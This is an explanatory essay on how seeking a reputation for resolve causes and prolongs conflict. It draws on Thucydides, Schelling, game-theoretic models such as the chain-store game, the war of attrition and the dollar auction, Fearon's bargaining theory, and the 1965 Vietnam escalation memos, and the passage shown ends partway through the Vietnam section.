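# Fighting for a Reputation for Resolve: How It Causes and Prolongs Conflict

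## What does it mean to fight for a reputation for resolve?

An actor has a reputation for resolve when others believe, based on its past conduct, that it is unlikely to back down in a certain class of disputes. It fights for that reputation when it accepts the losses of a conflict mainly to build or protect this belief, rather than to win the thing in dispute. Governments have given this reason for wars over distant territory, and duelists and gang members have given much the same reason for killing over an insult. Political scientists have studied the motive most closely in relations between states, where no court or police force has authority over the parties. They disagree about whether acting on it makes sense.

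One of the oldest recorded cases comes from Greece, shortly before war broke out between Athens and Sparta in 431 BC. Athens had barred the people of Megara, a small neighboring city, from Athenian harbors and the market of Athens. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (translation of 1914), reports that Spartan envoys made several demands, including an end to the Athenian siege of Potidaea, but made it very clear that revoking the Megara decree could prevent war. The Athenian leader Pericles urged Athenians to refuse. He knew that the decree looked like a slight cause for war, but in Thucydides' version of his speech he says that "this trifle contains the whole seal and trial of your resolution". He argued that if Athens gave way, the Spartans would conclude that it had obeyed out of fear and would at once demand something greater, while a firm refusal would teach them to treat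 the Athenians as equals. Athens refused, and the war that followed ended in 404 BC with Athens defeated.

Athens had a material interest in keeping the decree. *Megarian Decree*, on the history site Livius, explains it as a move against Corinth, a rival that Athens could not attack without bringing in Sparta. On this account, the decree showed other towns that they would suffer if they sided with Corinth, as Megara had done. The Spartans also wanted more than the decree's repeal, and in their final ultimatum they told Athens to leave the other Greeks independent. But Pericles based this part of his case on what the Spartans would think of a city that gave in, not on trade or Corinth.

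### The terms

Resolve is the willingness to bear the losses and risks of conflict rather than concede. Outsiders cannot observe it directly, so they have to estimate it from evidence such as past conduct. The stake is the value of the disputed issue, excluding any effect on reputation. For Athens in 431 BC, the stake was the value of the Megarian Decree itself.

Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) say in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* that "semantic confusion" has held back the study of these motives, and they offer a framework to clear it up. They define a reputation as any belief about an actor's lasting traits or tendencies that is based on its past actions. A state can have reputations for military strength, repaying its debts, standing by allies or ruthless retaliation, and two observers can hold different beliefs about the same state. The paper therefore recommends specifying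 what the reputation is for, who holds the belief, and whether the belief concerns a leader, a government or a whole nation.

A reputation for resolve also has limits set by what people think a commitment covers. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the Senkaku or Diaoyu islands, which both Japan and China claim. If nobody believes the American promise to defend Japan extends to those islands, the United States would lose little by failing to defend them. If China, Japan or even governments in Latin America believe it does, the same inaction would damage the United States' reputation.

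Credibility is the degree to which others believe that an actor will carry out a threat or promise. A reputation for resolve is one possible source of credibility. *Credibility and War Powers* (2014), an essay in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*, contrasts two main accounts. On the "past actions" account, people believe a state's threat because the state has carried out earlier ones. On the "current calculus" account, they consider whether the state has the power to act now and enough interest in doing so. If the second account is right, a state that has bluffed before can still make a credible threat, as long as it has the forces available and a great deal to lose.

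Threats can be used to stop an action, which is deterrence, or to force an action or a concession, which is compellence. In either case, Dafoe and colleagues argue, conflict is often a contest of expectations, in which one country backs down if the other convinces it that it intends to stand firm. A reputation for resolve helps a state win such contests and also commits it to future fights. Suppose that a state fights hard over every challenge to its colonies. Rivals come to expect this, and because that expectation saves the state trouble, the state has a reason to fight for the next colony regardless of that colony's worth. Rivals who can see this reason will believe that the state will fight. For this to work, the future benefits of the reputation must sufficiently outweigh what the state gives up to uphold it now, and failing to uphold the reputation must seriously damage it.

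Face, honor and status are closely related to reputation, and people often use the words interchangeably. Face is an actor's expectation of the deference that others will show it, and a public concession can damage it. Dafoe and colleagues, following the political scientist Barry O'Neill, note that a humiliation generally does much less damage when the people who saw it do not know whether anyone else did. Honor is a standard of conduct, often including readiness to answer insult with force, that people value for itself as well as for its effects. In many cultures, people think worse in every respect of someone who loses honor through cowardice, lying or disobedience. Status is a recognized position in a ranking of who defers to whom. An actor has less control over its status than over its reputation, because status depends more on what a community grants. When one member gains status, the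 position of at least one other changes.

### Instrumental and intrinsic motives

An actor may want a reputation for resolve for its later benefits (an instrumental motive) or for its own sake (an intrinsic one). Pericles appealed to both. His warning that giving in would lead to a greater demand was instrumental. He appealed to pride at least as much as to prudence when he told the Athenians that even a small claim amounts to slavery if an equal presses it as a command before trying a legal settlement.

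Many scholars have tried to show that one motive or the other drives leaders, a debate that Dafoe and colleagues call largely futile. A motive that comes from culture, or varies from person to person, may still serve a purpose, since a culture may have shaped it to do so. A motive that led to disaster may also have served a purpose, because a sensible gamble can turn out badly. Pride, anger and family honor can also be useful because they can make threats automatic, and the most effective threats are automatic. An American nuclear strike in reply to a Soviet attack on Europe would have been suicidal, but Dafoe and colleagues argue that it would not prove the policy behind it irrational, because a prior commitment to strike might have been the best way to prevent the attack.

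This makes the two motives very hard to separate in any one decision, but they can lead to different choices when no later dispute is expected or nobody relevant is watching. Someone who cares about honor for itself may then keep fighting, while someone who wants the reputation only for its uses has no reason to.

### From honor to face

Writers have named such motives as causes of war for more than two thousand years. In the *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Athenian envoys at Sparta defend their city's empire by saying that fear first drove Athens to enlarge it, and that honor and interest followed. Shortly after, in a passage that *A Trip Through Thucydides (Fear, Honor and Interest)* (2019) reprints, they give all three as reasons for refusing to give it up. Dafoe and colleagues read "honor" here broadly, to include reputation, glory and standing.

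The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), also found three principal causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence (meaning distrust) and glory. Competition makes men attack for gain, diffidence for safety, and glory for reputation. Men who fight for glory, he wrote, use violence over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion", and the slight may be directed at them or at their family, friends, nation or profession. Hobbes saw a purpose in this violence. A man who injures those who despise him forces them to value him more highly, and he forces third parties to do so "by the example".

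The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the argument its best-known modern form in *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he wrote that face is "one of the few things worth fighting over". By "face" he meant other governments' beliefs about how a country will act, not its pride, so the term is nearly equivalent to a reputation for resolve. Writing about the Cold War, he argued that failing to answer Soviet probes in one part of the world would invite bolder ones elsewhere. A place of little value in itself could therefore be worth defending because of what Soviet leaders would learn about how the United States would act in other places. On this view, the fighting in Korea showed them a degree of resolve that they could not otherwise have seen.

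The value of fighting for a reputation for resolve depends on how much observers use a state's behavior in one dispute to predict its behavior in the next. Early deterrence theorists largely assumed this connection was strong rather than demonstrating it. *Credibility and War Powers* gives a deliberately absurd counterexample. If the United States drew a "red line" over fishing on behalf of Micronesia and then backed down, Iran would hardly conclude that every American red line was a bluff.

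### The charge of needless war

Since the 1990s, several political scientists have argued that Schelling's belief causes unnecessary wars. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics* (1996), examined a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. Daryl Press, in a passage quoted on Dartmouth's website, argues that a country's credibility in a crisis comes from its power and interests, and that countries that went to war to look resolute wasted "vast sums of money and, much worse, thousands of lives". Shiping Tang wrote in 2005 of a "cult of reputation" among policy elites. He went further than Press, arguing that reputations for resolve cannot form between states at all because no authority stands above them. Christopher Fettweis, in *Resolute Eagle or Paper Tiger?* (2005), used what he called the "credibility imperative"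 to explain American foreign policy.

Telhami (2013), in *Questioning Credibility*, gives one explanation of how a mistaken belief of this sort can lead to war. He argues that in the middle of the 20th century, American leaders intent on defending their country's credibility lost sight of which interests were vital, and so ended up intervening in Korea and Vietnam. If credibility is at stake everywhere, even remote places matter. Telhami adds that protecting credibility can require further action after the first fight, and he thinks leaders should ask whether the interest at stake is worth the next escalation.

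### When is a fight unnecessary?

The critics' charge can mean several things, and a fight may be unnecessary in one sense but not in another. For the three tests that follow, let *c* be one side's losses from a fight, *v* the value of the stake it secures by fighting, and *d* the value of deterring later challenges by fighting.

- The stake test: the fight costs more than the stake, so *c* > *v*.
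- The deterrence test: the fight costs more than the stake plus the deterrence it buys, so *c* > *v* + *d*.
- The settlement test: both sides would have preferred a settlement that was available.

Suppose a border post is worth 10 units to a state, which loses 30 fighting to hold it. The fight is unnecessary by the stake test. If holding the post also deters later demands worth 25, the state comes out 5 ahead, and the fight is worthwhile by the deterrence test. Now suppose the rival also loses 30, and the two could have agreed to share the post on terms that made neither look weak. The fight is then unnecessary by the settlement test, even though it serves the first state better than surrender would have.

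Fights for reputation are almost by definition unnecessary under the stake test, which is why they look strange from outside. That would not have troubled Schelling, who disagrees with his critics about the size of *d*. He could have accepted the settlement test. In the passages from *Arms and Influence* that the Stimson Center reproduces, he describes diplomacy as a search for outcomes that both parties prefer to some of the alternatives, and he says that even parties who don't trust each other share an interest in avoiding mutual damage.

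These quantities are all hard to measure, especially *d*, which consists of challenges that never came. Dafoe and colleagues insist that a fair judgment of a decision must use what the leaders could have known at the time, so *c*, *v* and *d* should stand for reasonable expectations. The deterrence test also leaves out any satisfaction people take in honor for its own sake. A duelist who would sincerely rather die than live with an insult may fail the test without having miscalculated.

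The Megara decree shows how widely the answers can differ. Judged against the decree alone, a war of that length was clearly unnecessary. Under the deterrence test, the answer depends on whether Sparta would have followed a concession with a greater demand, which nobody found out because Athens never conceded. Under the settlement test, it depends on whether the Spartans would have kept the peace once the decree was revoked. They indicated that they might, but Pericles did not believe their demands would end there.

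### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about reputation usually mix three claims that each need their own evidence: that leaders care about reputation, that observers judge by it, and that fighting for it is worthwhile.

Scholars largely agree that leaders care about their reputation for resolve. *Credibility and War Powers* cites statements to this effect by Presidents Truman on Korea, Reagan on Central America, Clinton on Somalia and Obama on Syria. Foreign Policy's *America Has an Unhealthy Obsession With Credibility* (2022) calls the appeal to credibility the most predictable feature of any American foreign policy debate. Speeches alone would be weak evidence, since a president who wants a war for other reasons may invoke credibility to sell it, but states' behavior also suggests that leaders care about reputation. Dafoe and colleagues cite work by Todd Sechser, who found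 that states resist compellent threats more often when the challenger is nearby, militarily powerful or has a history of aggression. A state is most likely to face these challengers again, so its reputation with them should matter most.

Scholars dispute whether observers judge by reputation. Jennifer Lind, in a commentary on Dartmouth's website, gives the example of Beijing in 2013. Chinese leaders might reason that Obama would not defend Japan because he had not bombed Syria, or they might look at the strength of the US Seventh Fleet and the American interest in Japan. Critics who searched the historical record report that leaders judge by strength and interests. Dafoe and colleagues reply that such searches can miss beliefs that leaders all share and therefore never state. In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), Robert Jervis, Keren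 Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler saw new books moving toward consensus that reputation matters in world politics, though still without a full explanation of how observers form their judgments.

The claim that fighting for a reputation is worthwhile is the most demanding of the three. It requires that observers draw inferences from the fight, that the observers who matter draw the intended one, and that the change in their behavior, together with the stake itself, is worth more than what is lost in fighting. Any of these conditions can fail. *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel 2013) quotes a passage by Mercer about North Korea's attack on the South in 1950. According to Mercer, US secretary of state Dean Acheson was certain that American credibility was at stake and thought the West European allies were close to panic over whether the United States would act. The French were in fact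 worried that the Americans would be too resolute and would start a world war over a place that France considered strategically unimportant.

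## How can two calculating sides spend more on a quarrel than it is worth?

A defender's reputation for resolve can prevent most fights with a series of challengers who have no such reputation to protect. When both sides have one to protect, the same kind of reasoning can lead them to spend several times what the disputed issue is worth. Small mathematical models from economics and biology show how each outcome arises.

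### One defender and many challengers

The German economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war. A state with a row of disputed border posts faces the same structure, so the chain can stand for any defender and the rivals for challengers. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, gave each challenger a payoff of 0 for staying out, *b* for entering if the defender yields, and *b* − 1 for entering if the defender fights. Since *b* lies between 0 and 1, a fight leaves the challenger worse off than staying out. The defender gets 0 for yielding, loses 1 by fighting, and gets *a*, which is more than 1, whenever a challenger stays out.

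Selten showed that if everyone knows everyone's payoffs, a defender can't scare off later challengers by fighting the first few, even though that strategy seems obvious. The last challenger will enter because the defender will have no one left to deter and will yield. Fighting the next-to-last challenger can't change that, so the defender will yield then too, and the challenger, foreseeing this, will enter. The same reasoning applies to each earlier challenger, back to the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that, by this logic, a challenger would expect no resistance even from a defender that had fought every earlier one.

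Both pairs of economists avoided this conclusion by adding a little doubt. In Kreps and Wilson's version, challengers believe with some small probability *p* that the defender is "tough", meaning that it prefers fighting to yielding. An ordinary defender loses from each fight but can now profit overall by imitating a tough one, because yielding even once would reveal that it is ordinary, and every later challenger would enter.

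A challenger that enters can expect *b* minus the probability of a fight, so it stays out when that probability is above *b*. If only one challenger is left, an ordinary defender will yield, so the probability of a fight is *p*, and doubt about the defender is enough to deter the challenger if *p* is above *b*.

With two challengers left and *p* below *b*, an ordinary defender has a reason to fight, but it can't gain by always fighting, because a fight would then reveal nothing and the last challenger would enter anyway. If it never fought, a fight would prove it was tough, so it would be tempted to fight. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, it fights just often enough that a fight raises the challengers' belief to *b*. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the overall probability of a fight is then *p*/*b*.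 The next challenger stays out if this is above *b*, that is, if *p* is above *b*². Repeating the step shows that with *k* challengers left, the next one stays out if *p* is above *b*ᵏ.

Suppose that *b* is 0.5 and that ten challengers each start out thinking there is a 5% chance that the defender is tough. The threshold is about 0.1% for the first challenger, 3.1% for the sixth and 6.25% for the seventh. So the first six stay out, even though each thinks it 95% likely that the defender would lose by fighting. The seventh enters, with a 40% chance of meeting a fight. If the defender yields, the last three also enter. If it fights, the remaining challengers put the chance that it is tough at 12.5%, which is exactly the eighth challenger's threshold.

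In this example, fights can happen only in the last four encounters. If the first challenger entered by mistake, an ordinary defender would fight, and with *a* equal to 2 it would lose 1 to keep payoffs of 2 from each of the next five challengers. That fight fails the stake test but easily passes the deterrence test. Milgrom and Roberts found that as the challengers' doubt shrinks toward zero, so does the probability of a fight, while the threat of one can still deter entry. A one-sided reputation can therefore be valuable while producing very little violence, so counting only the fights misses most of its effect.

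Real examples are harder to interpret. Milgrom and Roberts cite early twentieth-century government studies which found that shipping lines sent out "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors, but they admit it is difficult to tell whether the lines did this to deter later entrants.

### Two sides with reputations to keep

Kreps and Wilson then make the defender uncertain about the challenger too. The same challenger now returns repeatedly, and it may be a type that gains from entering even if the defender fights. Staying out marks the challenger as weak, just as yielding marks the defender as weak. This produces a game of chicken. In each round, each ordinary side has a small chance of giving in and a large chance of continuing. Once this contest begins, each ordinary side's expected payoff from the rest of the game is zero, whereas the defender in the one-sided case earned *a* from nearly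 every challenger.

The contest requires both sides to have later rounds to play. When Kreps and Wilson replaced the returning challenger with a series of identical challengers who each play once, a weak first challenger nearly always stayed out, because it could not gain later from pretending to be strong.

Kreps and Wilson note that their two-sided game closely resembles the war of attrition, a contest in which both sides suffer losses for as long as it lasts and the first to quit gives up the prize. The British biologist John Maynard Smith had used this model to explain animal displays, which are contests without physical contact that the animal that continues longer wins. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974), he showed that no fixed stopping time can be stable. If every animal stopped at the same moment, one that held on slightly longer would always win.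 If that moment were late enough, an animal would do better by leaving at once. In the stable pattern, stopping times are unpredictable, with short contests common and very long ones rare.

A short calculation gives the average loss in such a contest. Let *W* be the difference to each side between winning and quitting, and let *c* now be what each side loses per period rather than its total losses. A side that stays in slightly longer loses *c* times the extra time, but gains *W* if the opponent quits during it. The loss and the expected gain balance when the opponent quits at a rate of *c*/*W* per period. They have to balance, because otherwise one side would prefer either to leave immediately or never to leave.

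If both sides quit at this rate, the contest ends at a rate of 2*c*/*W* and lasts *W*/(2*c*) periods on average. Together the two sides spend 2*c* per period, so their average joint spending is *W*, the whole gap between winning and quitting.

Suppose two sides are fighting over a border post worth 10 to whichever gets it, and each loses 1 per period. On average, the contest lasts 5 periods and the two sides lose 10 between them. If the winner also gains 20 in reputation and the quitter loses 20, the gap between winning and quitting rises from 10 to 50.

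| | Stake only | Stake and reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between winning and quitting (*W*) | 10 | 50 |
| Average length in periods | 5 | 25 |
| Average joint cost | 10 | 50 |
| Value of the outcome to both sides together | 10 | 10 |
| Average joint result | 0 | −40 |

The fight is now five times as long and as costly, but the two sides together still gain only a border post, because the winner's gain of 20 cancels the quitter's loss of 20. Neither side has miscalculated, since each expects to lose 20 on average by fighting, exactly what it would lose by quitting at the start. The model also implies that leaders who care more about reputation will fight longer, a prediction that the political scientists Allan Dafoe and Devin Caughey later tested on American presidents.

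Individual contests vary a great deal around these averages. Even when only the post is at stake, the two sides together spend more than it is worth about 37% of the time. When reputation is also at stake, each side on its own spends more than the post is worth in about two-thirds of contests.

Maynard Smith saw that his result could look absurd, since animals that used as much energy fighting over food as the food gave them would starve. He answered that the prize is the advantage of winning over losing, not the value of the thing itself. For two birds that want the same territory, the prize is the difference between breeding there and breeding in the next-best place. A reputation can increase this difference without making the territory itself more valuable.

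### When reputational gains cancel

Reputational gains and losses cancel most clearly when the same two rivals expect to keep quarrelling. If winning today makes the other side give way over the next border post, one side gains the post and the other loses it. Fighting for that future advantage may make sense for each side and still be pure waste for the two combined.

The totals change if the reputation prevents later fights. In the example with ten challengers, the defender's reputation averts real losses, because a challenger who stays out also avoids a fight. Third parties also affect the totals. Other neighbors may leave the winner alone, while the loser may attract new challengers, so that some of what it gives up goes to them rather than to the winner.

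The example also assumes that two similar sides behave in the same way, but they need not. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that when each side has private information, such as how hungry it is, the war of attrition generally has a range of other equilibria. In these, two rivals behave very differently because of a visible difference that does not affect the payoffs.

Maynard Smith had already found that an irrelevant difference, such as who arrived first, could settle a contest with little loss to either side. If animals expect the latecomer to retreat, the latecomer does best to retreat. He described an experiment by Hans Kummer with hamadryas baboons, in which a male that had watched another male pair up with a female for 15 minutes did not fight him for her. When Kummer reversed the males' roles with a different female, the first arrival again kept her. The wasteful contests in the table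 are therefore most likely where the two sides share no rule about who should give way.

### Pretending to be stubborn

In the war of attrition, each side can only wait or quit. Real rivals can also make offers, but Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, showed why they may not simply meet in the middle, even when both are very probably reasonable.

In their model, two people have to divide something that loses value to them as they wait. Each has a small chance of being stubborn by nature, which means that he always demands a certain share and never accepts less. An ordinary bargainer would take less to get a quick deal, but he can start by making the same demand as a stubborn one and then refuse to lower it.

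If one side proposes a compromise, it shows that it isn't stubborn, while its opponent still might be. The opponent then has good reason to keep pretending to be stubborn. Abreu and Gul, building on work by Roger Myerson, found that when the two sides can make offers in quick succession, the side that has revealed itself gives in to the other's full demand almost at once. Offering a compromise therefore gains a side no more than surrendering would, so each side waits for the other to give in.

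Suppose two equally patient people have 100 to divide and each demands 75. Each gets 75 if the other gives in and 25 if he gives in himself. By the same logic as in the war of attrition, an ordinary bargainer gets only 25 on average, the same as if he gave in immediately. Delay destroys more than half of the 100. This remains true however small the chance that either side really is stubborn.

If bargainers can choose among many demands, however, the delay disappears as the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero. Someone who sticks to a modest demand becomes convincing sooner than someone who sticks to a greedy one, so greedy bargainers have to give in early and bargainers do better by asking for less. The waste is therefore greatest when each side can plausibly hold only one or two extreme positions, as was nearly the case in the quarrel over Megara.

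### The dollar auction

The American economist Martin Shubik turned this kind of trap into a party game. *The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes an auction for a dollar bill. The highest bidder gets the dollar, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay what he bid.

Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) goes through the bidding. Suppose one player has bid 20 cents and the other 25. The first can quit and lose 20 cents, or bid 30 and perhaps win 70. The second player then faces the same choice. Once their bids add up to more than a dollar, the auctioneer is sure to make a profit. When the bids stand at 95 cents and a dollar, the player who is behind can quit and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only 5 if the other stops. The reasoning is the same at every level:

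| Own bid | Rival's bid | Result of quitting | Result of raising, if the rival then quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.25 | −$0.20 | +$0.70 |
| $0.50 | $0.55 | −$0.50 | +$0.40 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | −$0.95 | −$0.05 |
| $2.50 | $2.55 | −$2.50 | −$1.60 |

In every row, raising and winning leaves the player 90 cents better off than quitting, because he adds 10 cents to his own bid and wins a dollar. The raise is therefore worth making whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the rival will stop. What he has already bid doesn't affect this choice, because he pays it either way. Each raise can be reasonable even though neither player would have started if he had known how far they would go.

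Shubik reported that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon" at parties, and he advised holding the auction when spirits were high. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (2017) finds that, contrary to Shubik's conjecture, no equilibrium of the original game raises more on average than the prize is worth, so pure calculation would not produce such sums on average. *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) reports on a live version with 1,395 people, some of whom faced AI bidders. The typical pair's average price was half the prize, though 14.2% of pairs averaged more than the prize.

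So if calculating players regularly overspend on a dollar, something besides the dollar must depend on winning. That could be reputation. If everyone at the party will remember who backed down, the winner gains a reputation for resolve along with the dollar, while the loser hurts his own reputation and still loses his bid.

Uncertainty about the rival's limit matters too. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, solved the game for two players who know exactly how much money each other has, bid in nickels, and cannot make threats or deals. With $2.50 each, the first player should open at 60 cents and the other should drop out at once. The reasoning works backward from the limit. A player who has already bid $1.55 would rather jump to $2.50 and lose $1.50 than quit and lose $1.55, so the rival cannot make him quit by bidding less than $2.50. Likewise, a player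 who has bid 60 cents would rather go to $1.55 and lose 55 cents than quit and lose 60 cents. The rival sees this and never enters, so the opening bidder makes 40 cents.

### Why don't they settle first?

In all these contests, both sides would have been better off reaching the same result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this the central puzzle about war. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 would leave both better off. The width of this bargaining range depends on how much the two sides would lose by fighting.

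To explain a war, then, we have to show why the two sides missed a better deal, as well as why a state expected to gain more than it lost by fighting. Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might miss such a deal. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep to an agreement. Powell (2006) describes the first problem as a trade-off between risk and return. A state that offers more is more likely to avoid war, but it gives up more than it needed to if the rival would have settled for less.

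Reputation contributes to both problems. Fearon says that one reason a state might exaggerate its willingness to fight is to deter future challenges. An irresolute state would make the same bold statements as a resolute one, so such statements are not very convincing. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and such warnings did little to change German minds. To be believed, a state has to do something that a less resolute one would avoid, such as mobilizing troops, but those actions can themselves bring on the war.

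Pericles' argument about Megara is an example of the trust problem, since no Spartan promise could have ruled out the further demands he expected.

Reputation can also eliminate the bargaining range if outsiders are watching. Suppose in Fearon's example that other states will see any compromise as weakness, costing each side $25 in later disputes with them, and that fighting avoids this loss. Each side now needs at least $55 to prefer a deal, but they have only $100 to divide. If one side's reputational loss is instead the other's gain, the two still have $100 between them, and some split will suit both. Reputations that matter only between the rivals can prolong a war, as in the border-post example, but they don't by themselves rule out a settlement.

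Two sides can settle even a winner-take-all contest without a long fight. Maynard Smith observed that rational beings in his game would agree to toss a coin, with the loser leaving at once. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses seem to have avoided damaging internal wars by using lotteries to assign construction contracts. But by Abreu and Gul's reasoning, whoever suggests the coin toss admits that he would accept less than his full demand, which weakens his bargaining position if the other side might still be stubborn.

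Private information does not make war certain. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions for war are necessary but not sufficient, so whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. Similarly, the war of attrition model gives the probability that a contest will last a long time but does not identify which contests will.

### What the results depend on

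The chain-store and bargaining models depend mainly on private information. Without it, Selten's defender yields to every challenger. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the point that a defender may fight even when every challenger knows it is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. The basic war of attrition requires even less uncertainty, since both sides know what the prize is worth and are unsure only about when the other will quit.

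A defender's behavior affects its reputation only if later opponents can see it. In the border-post example, if nobody who mattered could learn who had quit, neither side would gain or lose reputation, and the average joint cost would fall from 50 to 10. Hiding the result from third parties would not be enough if the reputation mattered mainly between the two rivals, who can hardly hide it from each other.

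There must also be enough future disputes, and the actor has to care about them. Kreps and Wilson found that an ordinary defender yields to the first challenger if it values each period less than 1/(*a* + 1) as much as the one before, which is one third when *a* is 2. Milgrom and Roberts found that a firm will accept larger losses to build a reputation when it has more markets left to defend.

The models' results also depend on what opponents suspect about each other. Challengers stay away from Selten's defender because they think it might enjoy fighting, and Kreps and Wilson admit that small changes in such assumptions greatly alter the outcome. They suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the right small doubt, and they add that game theory doesn't help with that choice. Finding out whether real opponents hold the doubts that make fighting worthwhile therefore requires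 historical and experimental evidence.

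## Did the United States stay in Vietnam to protect its credibility?

American leaders defended the Vietnam War in much the same terms Pericles used about Megara. Their secret memos later became public, so historians can compare the reasons they gave voters with those they gave each other.

The United States had supported South Vietnam since 1954 against communist North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas in the South. By early 1965 the South was losing. The United States had 23,300 advisers there at the start of that year and more than 184,000 troops at the end of it (Basha i Novosejt, 2019, *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions*).

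### Escalation in 1965

On 7 February 1965, after a Viet Cong attack killed eight Americans at Pleiku, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, recommended sustained bombing of North Vietnam. He put the odds of success between 25% and 75% in a memo reprinted in *McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara* on Encyclopedia.com. Even if the bombing failed, he wrote, "the policy will be worth it". It would counter the charge that the United States had not done all it could, and it would make guerrilla war elsewhere more punishing to wage. In the terms of the deterrence test, Bundy expected *d* to justify the campaign even if the United States lost the stake, *v*. But he weakened his case by adding that failure in Vietnam for any reason would gravely reduce America's ability to deter such wars.

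On 24 March John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, drafted *Proposed Course of Action re: Vietnam* (1965), which Hostos Community College reprints, for Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara. In an annex he gave each American aim a weight:

- 70%: avoiding "a humiliating US defeat (to our reputation as a guarantor)".
- 20%: keeping South Vietnam, and then neighboring territory, out of Chinese hands.
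- 10%: letting the South Vietnamese "enjoy a better, freer way of life".

McNaughton added that helping a friend was not an aim. He thought that efforts inside South Vietnam would probably fail to prevent a collapse, but that it was essential for the United States to come out of the war as a "good doctor" that had "kept promises, been tough, taken risks, gotten bloodied". A doctor who loses a patient can keep his reputation if people see that he tried everything. McNaughton listed the communists, the South Vietnamese, America's allies and the American public as the people who had to see the United States make this effort.

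Johnson made a similar argument in public. In an April speech at Johns Hopkins University, reprinted in KC Johnson's *Vietnam & Cold War*, he said that abandoning South Vietnam would shake the faith of people "from Berlin to Thailand" in America's word.

By July the Viet Cong had regained the initiative, and McNamara set out three options in a memo dated July 20. The first was to withdraw, almost certainly on terms "humiliating the United States and very damaging to our future effectiveness". The second was to hold on with about 75,000 troops, which he thought would only postpone the choice. He recommended the third, an increase to about 175,000 troops by October, with perhaps 100,000 more in early 1966. He warned that American deaths might reach about 500 a month by the end of 1965.

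On 28 July Johnson announced an increase to 125,000 men. UMass Boston's *Why We are in Viet-Nam* (1965) reproduces his statement, in which he said that if the United States were driven out of Vietnam, "no nation can ever again have the same confidence in American promise". He also cited the pledges of three presidents and the lesson of Munich, where Britain and France had given in to Hitler in 1938.

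### George Ball's dissent

According to the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, Under Secretary of State George Ball was the only one of Johnson's main advisers on Vietnam to argue for de-escalation (excerpted in Famous Trials, *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*). In *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, Ball (1965) told the White House on 1 July that nobody could promise victory, however many troops it sent. He wanted to cap the force at 72,000 and negotiate, even though he expected the communists to end up in control.

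Ball accepted that leaving would hurt the country's reputation, but he thought his colleagues had greatly exaggerated the damage from a compromise. He preferred a limited humiliation now to the risk of a much larger one after a long war.

If the two sides judged escalation only by its effect on reputation, they had to disagree about the chance of winning or about how much more damaging a later defeat would be than an early exit. Suppose the United States would have lost 20 units of reputation by leaving in 1965, 60 by losing after a major war, and none by winning. Fighting is then the better choice for its reputation if the chance of winning is above two-thirds. In July 1965, McNaughton himself estimated that even 200,000 to 400,000 troops would give only a 50-50 chance of a "win" by 1968. At those odds, escalation was justified only if a later defeat would be less than twice as damaging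 as an early exit, and counting the war's deaths would lower that limit further.

On 21 July, according to the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, Johnson asked Ball whether other countries would not call Uncle Sam "a paper tiger" and whether breaking the word of three presidents would not be an irreparable blow. Ball answered that it would be worse to show that "the mightiest power in the world is unable to defeat guerrillas".

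The two men were partly talking about different reputations. Johnson feared for the country's reputation for resolve and keeping promises. A long, losing war could improve that reputation while ruining the country's reputation for military competence and good judgment, which was Ball's concern.

They also disagreed about whose view of American credibility mattered. Ball said that Western Europeans cared about American troops in Berlin, not in Vietnam. He cited the US ambassador to Japan's view that the Japanese would rather see America cut its losses than fight a long war. Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, replied that Japan's prime minister fully supported the war. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was thinking mainly of adversaries. If the communist world learned that the United States would not see its commitments through, he said, "I don't know where they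 will stay their hand." In a memo of 1 July, he had called the integrity of the American commitment the main pillar of peace throughout the world.

This debate may have had little effect on the decision. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 a*, a chronology, records that on 17 July McNamara's deputy told him the president had already approved sending 34 American battalions. McNamara had not yet submitted his memo, and Johnson's exchange with Ball took place four days later. The notes of the meeting are therefore better evidence of how officials justified the war to one another than of how Johnson decided.

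### How each step made leaving harder

Supporters and opponents of escalation agreed that the more the United States put into Vietnam, the more humiliating it would be to leave.

Bombing was the easiest step to reverse. *Phase I in the Build-Up of U.S. Forces* (2011), a declassified volume of the Pentagon Papers, notes that the government could have stopped it almost as easily as it started it. McNaughton had even worked out how officials could level off the raids without appearing to have failed. They could quietly stop describing the raids as an attempt to break the North's will and present them as a way to block supplies.

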